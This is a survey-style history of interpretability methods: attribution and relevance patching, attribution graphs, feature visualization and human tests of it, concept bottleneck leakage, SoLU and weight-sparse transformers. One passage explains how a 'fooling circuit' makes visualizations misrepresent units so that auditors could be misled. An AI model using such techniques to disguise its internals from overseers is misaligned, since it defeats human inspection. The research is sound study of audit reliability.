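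Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can assign different scores in two networks that always give the same outputs. The objection is reasonable when the explanation is for a doctor, who needs to know how the output depends on the image. It matters less to someone studying a network's internal parts, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

### From a patch to a gradient

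Activation patching needs a separate run for every part tested. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-word prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda worked on a faster approximation at Anthropic in early 2022 and called it *attribution patching*.

Let *f*(*a*) be the output when one activation has the value *a* and everything else comes from the receiving run. The activation is *a*₀ in that run and *a*₁ in the run that supplies the patch. The true effect of the patch is *f*(*a*₁) − *f*(*a*₀). For a small change, a function is nearly a straight line:

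f(a₁) ≈ f(a₀) + (a₁ − a₀) · ∇f(a₀)

Subtracting *f*(*a*₀) from both sides gives the estimate:

effect of the patch ≈ (a₁ − a₀) · ∇f(a₀)

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. The rest is multiplication and addition. Nanda estimates that this makes the GPT-2 XL search about 30,000 times faster.

The formula is closely related to older ones. If the patch sets the activation to zero, the estimate becomes −*a*₀ · ∇*f*(*a*₀), which is gradient times input at a hidden layer with the sign reversed. Gradient times input therefore estimates how much the output would drop if one set the activation to zero. Replacing the difference *a*₁ − *a*₀ with a concept vector gives the directional derivative that TCAV uses.

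Attribution patching also has the same weakness as other methods based on a single gradient. Suppose the output is max(0, *a* − 1) and the patch raises *a* from 0 to 3. The function is flat below *a* = 1, so the gradient at 0 is 0 and attribution patching predicts no change, but the output rises from 0 to 2.

Integrated gradients gets this right. Along the way from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the other two thirds, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 2. Reversing the patch, so that *a* falls from 3 to 0, shows that the plain gradient can also overstate an effect:

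| Method | *a* rises from 0 to 3 | *a* falls from 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true change) | +2 | −2 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | +2 | −2 |

Integrated gradients is pointless for a single activation, because it needs many gradient computations and one ordinary patch gives the exact effect. It saves time only when it moves many activations together. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions add up to the total effect of patching all of them, but not that each attribution equals the effect of patching that activation alone.

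An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the difference. The output is the smaller of two numbers, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The output therefore rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number. Patching either number alone into the (0, 0) run leaves the output at 0, because the other number is still 0. Setting either back to 0 in the (1, 3) run lowers the output by 1, so by that test both are essential. All of these results are correct, but they measure different things. An analyst who finds no effect when patching in one direction should therefore try the other before concluding that a part is irrelevant.

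Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses that slower methods then check. In early experiments, it approximated patches to single attention heads well but did badly on patches to the *residual stream*, the running total to which all layers add. When generating hypotheses, a false negative is worse than a false positive, because the analyst never goes back to a part that appears not to matter. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that produce false negatives, corrected for both, and added a way to bound the probability that some false negatives remain.

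In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used the simple version of attribution patching to score the connections between parts, then removed the least important ones. This identified the parts responsible for a task better than existing automated methods, which relied on full activation patching.

Nanda acknowledged the link to attribution research from the start. *Attribution Patching* discusses earlier gradient-based work, describes integrated gradients as a favourite, and notes that the method transfers easily from inputs to internal activations. Nanda had found no earlier work that used gradients to approximate patching, and claimed only that step as new. Nanda credits Chris Olah with suggesting gradient-based approximations. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the field from work on saliency maps, which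 had by then failed several tests, but his suggestion helped bring the mathematics of saliency maps into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the return of gradient attribution as a sign that the community had given up its original contrast with saliency.

An attribution patching score predicts the result of an experiment that anyone can run to check it, whereas a saliency map leaves a person to judge whether the highlighted pixels make sense.

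### Relevance propagation returns

XAI researchers were directly involved in the next borrowing. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP and calls the result *relevance patching*. Rezaei Jafari and Eberle belong to the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin, which helped develop LRP ten years earlier, and Nanda is a co-author. The paper cites both XAI work on attribution and earlier work on patching, including Vig and colleagues.

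Language models contain operations for which gradient times input gives misleading totals. When a network multiplies 3 by 4, for example, gradient times input assigns the full product of 12 to each factor, for a total of 24. LRP's rule for products gives each factor 6. For attention, the rule treats the attention weights as constants, so each head adds up information from other words in fixed proportions. The rule for normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, treats the scaling factor as a constant.

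Another rule covers the smooth version of max(0, *z*) that many language models use. This function multiplies *z* by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with *z*, and LRP holds the factor constant. If the failed example uses this smooth version, raising *a* from 0 to 3 increases the output by 2.11. Attribution patching predicts −0.25, because the curve slopes slightly downwards at the starting point. Relevance patching predicts +0.48, which has the right sign but is much too small. Like attribution patching, it relies on the network's behaviour in the receiving run, so it can't fully account for a neuron that the patch switches on.

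In practice, relevance patching was often much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They measured how well each estimate correlated with true activation patching in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the most striking comparison, for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The advantage was generally greatest for feed-forward layers and the residual stream. On a second task, in which a small model had to match verbs to their subjects, relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients with less computation. Both tasks use short, regular sentences, so the results provide little evidence about how relevance patching would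 do on long or open-ended text.

*Attribution graphs*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply similar mathematics to the connections between features. The method replaces the feed-forward layers with an approximation built from more interpretable features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt. Once these are fixed, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its activation times a constant. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and the constant linking it to a feature for Austin is 1.5, the graph shows a connection of strength 3.

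This is gradient times input between internal features, and fixing the attention weights is the same step as in LRP's rule for attention. Nanda had also suggested this step in 2023 to make attribution patching more accurate. Because the weights are fixed, the graph leaves out how the model determined which words to attend to, and for some tasks that is most of the computation. The graph also describes the approximation rather than the original model, so researchers still have to intervene on the original to find out whether a connection in the graph is real.

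## Feature visualization: images that maximize a neuron's activation

Attribution starts from a given input, while *feature visualization* searches for an input that activates part of the network, such as a neuron, as strongly as possible. Machine learning researchers in Montreal published the idea in 2009 as *activation maximization*. A chain of citations links that work to mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers adopted the method rather than reinventing it.

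### Searching for the best input

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its inputs. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, look for the image

x* = the x that maximizes h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The length is fixed at ρ because otherwise scaling up the pixel values could often raise the activation without limit. The search starts from random pixels and computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. It then moves the image a small step along the gradient, rescales it to length ρ, and repeats until the activation stops rising.

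In the mole network, the first neuron computes d + r. Among inputs of length 1, it responds most strongly to d = r = 0.71, which is proportional to its weights, (1, 1). The second neuron computes r − d, so it responds most strongly to d = −0.71 and r = 0.71. This input correctly reflects the neuron's calculation, but it doesn't correspond to any photograph of a mole, because darkness can't be negative.

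Erhan and colleagues argued against the simpler method of looking through a data set for the images that activate the neuron most, because an analyst would then have to decide how many images to keep and guess what they have in common. They tried their search on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given neuron. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer led to a single pattern.

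### Noise and how to suppress it

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

maximize S(x) − λ‖x‖²

S(x) is the score for a class such as "goose", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used scores rather than probabilities because the search can raise a probability by making the other classes less likely, without making the picture any more like a goose.

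In modern image classifiers, gradient ascent without further constraints mostly produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, call the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine patterns that activate the neuron but don't occur in real life. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network give wrong answers. They suspect that layers that skip over pixels are partly responsible, though they don't fully understand the cause.

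A penalty on *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, can keep the search from returning fine stripes, which rarely appear in photographs. Suppose each image is a row of four pixels, and a neuron's activation is 2.0 for an edge, (1, 1, 0, 0), and 2.3 for stripes, (1, 0, 1, 0). A search for the highest activation would return the stripes. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty wouldn't change this, because the two images have the same length as vectors. But the total variation is 1 for the edge and 3 for the stripes. Subtracting half of it from the activation leaves 1.5 for the edge and 0.8 for the stripes, so the search would return the edge.

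Such a term, called a *regularizer*, builds in an assumption about real images, in this case that they are smooth. If the network did use this neuron to detect fine stripes, the penalty would hide that from the analyst.

*Feature Visualization* sorts regularizers into three families. The first penalizes or blurs differences between neighbouring pixels, which also weakens real edges. The second shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third restricts the search to images that are likely under a separate generative model. This gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what from the generative model.

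A clear image can still mislead if it shows only one of the things that activate a neuron. The image for one neuron, for example, looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had a fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated the neuron.

### Who built on whom

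Simonyan and colleagues credit Erhan and colleagues from the abstract onwards. Simonyan and colleagues' paper presented both feature visualization and saliency maps for image classifiers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later defined their field against saliency maps, while feature visualization became one of the methods they relied on most.

As an intern at Google, Chris Olah co-wrote *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post behind the psychedelic "DeepDream" pictures. He and his co-authors turned random noise into images of bananas, which worked only once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. They also amplified whatever a layer detected in a photograph, so that a cloud slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. The dumbbell picture that TCAV followed up also comes from this post. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*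 (Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) introduced further regularizers because earlier versions had given less recognisable images.

The 2017 article begins its history of the method with the 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues, which it credits with the core idea. Its acknowledgements name Andrea Vedaldi, who had worked on the 2013 paper, and Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who worked on TCAV. Kim and colleagues used the 2017 tools to visualize their own concept vectors. When Olah presented the Circuits research in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), he treated "feature visualization" and "activation maximization" as two names for one method and again credited the 2009 paper. His team used the pictures as "variable names" for neurons in InceptionV1, and thought they understood about 3,000 of about 10,000 neurons quite well.

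This was an acknowledged extension of earlier work, and the improvements, mainly better regularizers, were substantial. XAI researchers also kept using the method. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) surveyed it in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, written for a book on explainable AI, and noted that it can work without access to the model's training data. *Learned Features*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, teaches the method with an illustration from the 2017 article.

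Neuroscientists call the optimized pictures *maximally exciting images*. They cannot compute a gradient through a living brain, so one method is to train an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses and then optimize images for that network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) lists three neuroscience studies from 2019 that applied feature visualization. The exchange also ran from neuroscience to AI. Erhan and colleagues had compared their approach to the study of single neurons in the brain, and the 2017 article's reward for varied images drew on work about artistic style by Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge. These three later worked on *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) at a neuroscience centre in Tübingen. That paper searches for images that all excite a neuron but differ from each other as much as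 possible.

### Whether the pictures help people

Bethge also took part in the first careful tests of whether people learn anything from these pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, either optimized images made with the 2017 method or photographs from a data set. They then had to say which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly.

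Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. When participants were correct, they also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Accuracy was still higher with photographs when participants saw a single reference image (73% versus 65%). Both experts and lay people did better with photographs, and so did participants judging units that the researchers had picked because their visualizations looked easy to interpret.

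The task somewhat favours photographs, because the two images to choose between are also photographs. It also does not test the main argument for optimization. According to the 2017 article, optimization separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. For instance, dog eyes usually appear in dog faces, so photographs may not show which of the two activates a neuron.

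Prompted by comments on the first study, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy with the eyes uncovered. The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and each saw only one kind of reference image.

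| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

In the second task, people did better with optimized images than with no images, but not significantly better than with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered also did fairly well, with 63% accuracy, though it used no information about the unit.

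The second result is less decisive than the first because the task was hard. The square had a fixed size and often covered either more or less than the relevant feature, and even the two lead researchers, who answered every question, scored only 1 to 6 points above the crowd workers. This difficulty could have hidden a small difference between the methods. But if optimized images show causes and photographs don't, as was claimed, the difference should have been large enough to appear.

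### Pictures that a developer can fake

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether the pictures are reliable. They call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. To show that this is possible, they built a *fooling circuit* into InceptionV1. It contains a small classifier E whose output is 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. In simplified form, with a large constant k, the circuit computes:

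B = max(0, donut − kE)

C = max(0, feather − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of feathers activates the existing donut unit at 1 and the feather unit at 8. E is 1 for the photograph, so B is 0, C is 8, and the new unit A outputs 8, just as the feather unit does. During a visualization search, E is 0. If the noise activates the donut unit at 1 and the feather unit at 2, then C is 0 and A equals the donut unit's 1. The search can raise A only by making the image more like a donut, so an analyst gets a picture of a donut for a unit that detects feathers.

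Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimized images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do. A unit with a high enough threshold stays inactive for every photograph and activates only during visualization. They used this to make the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical, without changing its accuracy. A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor who relies on feature visualization.

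Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, InceptionV1. This experiment matters more, because most developers have no reason to sabotage their own networks. A good picture of the class "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. The researchers measured this similarity at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimized images scored close to 0, so an optimized cat was about as similar to photographs of pizzas as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

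They also proved that a function's highest and lowest points reveal little about the rest of it. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect visualization would be the same for both. At x = 0.5, however, the first is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.999. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting other values from the two extremes is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the value halfway between them. This result concerns the worst case, and the 82% in the first human study shows that the pictures do carry information about at least one real network.

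The main defence of the method predates these results. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that optimization establishes a causal link, because everything in the picture is there to make the neuron fire more. They accepted that a picture may show impossible geometry, as one did for a dog-head detector, but still found such pictures informative. They also proposed using the method alongside photographs from a data set, which would show how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it responds to anything else. Their case for curve detectors had five further arguments, including one that used weights they set by hand.

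Their causal claim is true of the optimized image, apart from whatever the regularizer contributed. The same cause may not be at work when the network processes a photograph, and the similarity test gives a reason to doubt that it is. But that test covered only units in the final layer, so it doesn't undermine the evidence about curve detectors, which are much earlier in the network.

In practice, the two sides are closer than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Been Kim is one of the paper's senior authors, and it thanks Olah for discussions. It recommends using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with data set examples and other methods. Olah and colleagues had largely used it that way. Based on the human studies, an analyst with time to look at only one kind of image should choose photographs.

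### From images to prompts

Image researchers still use the method. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to directions found by a sparse autoencoder in an image classifier. It combines the 2013 penalty on the image's length with a penalty on total variation, and also applies random transformations to the image.

Language models need a different kind of search because text can't be changed gradually, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Early attempts to optimize in a continuous space and then switch to the nearest real words failed on the language model BERT. The solution came from research on adversarial attacks, which looks for prompts that make a model produce objectionable content. For every position in a prompt, the gradient gives an estimate of how much each possible replacement word (or part of a word) would change the result, using the same straight-line approximation as attribution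 patching. The search then runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted this search to excite neurons, or any direction in activation space. Left to itself, it produces gibberish, the textual equivalent of noise, so they added a regularizer:

maximize activation − λ × (average surprise)

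The surprise measures how improbable each successive word is under a language model. The search runs with eight values of λ at once, so the analyst can choose between readable prompts and strongly activating ones. In a search for prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B continue with "dog", a fairly readable one ending in "quickly startle your" put "dog" narrowly ahead of the next most likely word. An unreadable string containing fragments of code gave "dog" a much larger lead.

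One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which an analyst would be very unlikely to find in a data set. But in 60 runs from different random starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Only results with activations above 5 were reliably about examples, so an analyst who stopped after one run could have misunderstood the neuron.

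Later work has concentrated on better searches. *ContextBench* (Graham and colleagues, 2025) provides 102 sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 2B as a common test, and traces its approach to the 2015 and 2017 work on images. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) builds up several groups of prompts from words to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them by replacing single words. It consistently found stronger activations than three earlier methods on features of the same model.

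A related method searches for an input that produces a particular activation instead of the highest one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) took a steering vector that makes a model answer in German and looked for text that would produce the same activations when added to the prompt. The text reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly, so a user with no access to the model's internals could get the same behaviour by typing the text.

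The language-model papers draw more on the original argument for feature visualization than on the tests of it. Cardoso and colleagues argue, as the 2017 article did, that optimized inputs avoid misleading correlations because they cause the activation. Neither they nor Thompson and colleagues mention the human studies when arguing for the method. Thompson and colleagues also consider it an advantage that their prompts activate neurons more strongly than any text in a data set. But in image models, the same gap between optimized inputs and natural data allowed Geirhos and colleagues to build units that respond only to visualizations.

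Cardoso and colleagues judge prompts by comparing the activations they produce with those produced by ordinary text. This measures how well the search worked, but not what a reader learns from the prompts. The task from the first human study would need few changes to work with text. Some readers would see optimized prompts and others would see ordinary sentences that activate the same feature, and both groups would predict which of two new sentences activates it more.

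## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through named concepts

Researchers use feature visualization, like most of the methods described so far, to find out what the parts of a trained network represent. XAI researchers have also built networks in which some neurons have a fixed meaning from the start. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Mechanistic interpretability researchers made little use of this design, but they later developed interpretable networks of their own. Since 2024, other researchers have begun to combine ideas from both fields.

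### From attributes to bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to two systems from 2009. Kumar and colleagues recognised faces, and Lampert and colleagues identified animals, by first predicting attributes that people can name. Neural networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate. The older approach remained popular mainly where training examples were scarce, because attributes carry over to new categories. For example, a system that already detects stripes and hooves needs few pictures of zebras to learn to recognise one.

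The idea returned in 2018 and 2019 under the name "semantic bottleneck". In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) expressed the whole content of an image in natural language at one point in the network, and tested whether this helped users detect failures. Losch and colleagues (2019) aligned the middle of an image segmentation network with named concepts, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, Marcos et al. (2020) point out in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* that a highly nonlinear network then turned those concepts into the output, which made it difficult to study how the concepts led to the result.

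Koh and colleagues offered a recipe that works for almost any network. The developer resizes one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and trains each neuron to predict its concept. The model then has two stages:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here *g* turns the input *x* into concept scores, and *f* turns the scores into the answer ŷ. There are three ways to train them:

1. *Independent*: *g* learns to predict the concepts from the images, and *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Only when the model is in use does *f* receive the scores from *g*.
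2. *Sequential*: *g* learns first, in the same way, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces.
3. *Joint*: both learn together, by minimizing (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

With λ = 0, joint training produces an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

### Knees and birds

The first test used 36,369 knee X-rays, which the model had to grade for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, are ones radiologists use to assign the grade. The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

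| Training | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the bird attributes correctly. When Koh and colleagues instead trained linear probes on the ordinary network, as TCAV does, the probes predicted about 91% correctly.

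The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and let the model recompute its answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model benefited most when they corrected all the concepts, because its second stage had learned from true labels. No radiologist took part, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a doctor and a model do better together would take careful human studies.

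With a bottleneck, the doctor in the TCAV study could have overridden the network's aneurysm score for a patient. If *f* were a weighted sum, she could also have seen how much weight it gave that score. Been Kim co-wrote both the TCAV paper and the bottleneck paper.

Correcting the concepts does not always improve predictions. In a joint model for grading knees, where λ = 0.01 put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, correcting them made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

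### A score that carries more than its concept

Suppose a model has to tell crows from blackbirds and has a single concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the concept is useless for this task. But the first stage outputs a score between 0 and 1, and imagine that large birds happen to get higher scores:

| Bird | Black wings? | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | 0.9 | 1 |
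| Blackbird | yes | 0.6 | 1 |

Any score above 0.5 means "present", so the concept predictions are perfect. But the second stage can learn to answer "crow" when the score is above 0.75 and "blackbird" when it is below, and it will always be right. A user who asks for an explanation is told that the bird has black wings, which is true but doesn't explain how the model distinguished the two species. This is *leakage*, which means that the concept's score carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not contain.

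Correcting a score can now also make the answer wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that the blackbird's wings are black and raises the score to 1, the answer changes to "crow". Koh and colleagues faced a version of this problem because the second stage of their sequential and joint bird models used raw scores, for which no single value means "present". They therefore set each corrected concept to a value near the top or bottom of its usual range.

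*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where *y* is the answer, *c* the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ their scores. *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. With equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the score leaves none. The leakage is therefore one bit, which is everything there is to know about the answer.

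### The studies that found leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to examine models trained on the same knee and bird data. The maps suggested that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying on the part of the image that shows it. The bird labels may have encouraged this, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A crow was labelled as having black wings even in a photograph that hid them, so the network had to infer wing colour from the rest of the bird.

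*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage without relying on saliency maps, which are weak evidence. Its model predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even through two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image. A model that used only the concepts could do no better than 50%, but this one scored 69%.

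They had trained this model sequentially, so the first stage had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. It still leaked information because a score for "is a four" depends on how much a digit looks like a four, which helps identify the digit.

Joint training can make the problem worse. In a second experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck included only two of them. The true values of those two determine the answer when they agree, but leave only a guess when they differ. If we pick a "yes" case and a "no" case at random, the answer is uncertain for both a quarter of the time, so the chance of ranking the "yes" case higher from the true values is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Its outputs for the two concepts evidently also encoded the third, and each output alone predicted the third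 concept with a ranking score of about 0.75.

Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating a useful score as evidence about the real-world concept it is named after. A model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well, but that doesn't show that tremors themselves predict it.

### Remedies, and an argument for leaving some leakage in

Two remedies failed in the same study. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare neuron to hold the missing concept, but it often held something else. They also tried *concept whitening*, which removes correlations between the concepts' representations. But uncorrelated representations can still depend on each other, and the researchers could predict each concept from the neurons assigned to the others.

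Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 works better. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with ordinary scores did well on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. With rounded scores, its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. The paper combines rounding with a method that estimates the model's uncertainty by repeating predictions with some neurons randomly switched off. When the unrounded predictions were averaged, information leaked again.

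Rounding only partly solves the problem, because many yes-or-no answers combined can also identify an image. Ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect.

Preventing leakage also lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this loss is too large. With only 22 concepts for the bird task, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A *hybrid* model with 500 additional, unnamed neurons beside the 22 named ones identified 73.3%, and it predicted the named concepts almost equally well.

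Correcting the concepts in earlier hybrids of this size had no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga solved this by inserting the true concept values during training and penalizing the model if its answer was then wrong. This encourages the second stage to use the named neurons for their intended meanings and to get only the remaining information from the others. After this training, the hybrid's accuracy rose as the concepts were corrected. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the leak-free model, about as many as two leak-free models share.

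This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. It is weaker evidence that the hybrid is as interpretable, because the comparison covers only the five largest weights. Suppose five named concepts each contribute 1 point to the score for "crow" and 500 unnamed neurons each contribute 0.05 points. The five largest contributions all have names, but they add up to only 5 of the 30 points. That may not matter to a birdwatcher who only wants to correct the model, but it would matter to someone auditing an applicant-screening model for discrimination, because the unnamed neurons could carry information about an applicant's race. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a model exploit misleading shortcuts, but sets this aside as a general problem of neural networks.

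### Why safety researchers started from finished models

Most mechanistic interpretability research tried to untangle networks that others had trained for performance. Concept bottlenecks were a poor fit for this work. They need a list of concepts and labelled examples of each, and nobody has such a list for everything a general-purpose language model does. A list written in advance is also likely to omit the unexpected behaviour that safety researchers most want to find. Finally, developers of the most capable models, which are the ones that worry these researchers, have little reason to accept a design that lowers performance.

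*Softmax linear units* were an early attempt to change the design after all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted neurons in language models to respond to one thing each. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many of them, an idea known as *superposition*. The researchers at Anthropic therefore replaced the function that each neuron applies to its input with

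SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the largest values. Each value is then multiplied by its share. If a feature has a neuron to itself, so that four neurons have the values (4, 0, 0, 0), the result is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This favors networks that put each feature on its own neuron.

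In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. The new function alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, but adding a normalisation step restored the performance. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that this worked partly because spread-out features could pass through as small values, which the normalisation then enlarged. They concluded that the change may make some features readable by hiding others.

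Elhage and colleagues' finding closely resembles leakage. In both cases, a neuron appears to represent one thing while small differences in its value carry something else to the next layer. The researchers looked for this problem in their own design and reported it prominently.

### Networks with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers went further and removed most of the connections. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

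They then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models of similar ability. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

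Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error is stronger evidence of understanding than giving a neuron a plausible label.

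Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. They suggest using sparse models to study small examples, or training one alongside an ordinary model to help explain the ordinary model. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can understand many of the remaining weights individually, which is far less often possible in ordinary models.

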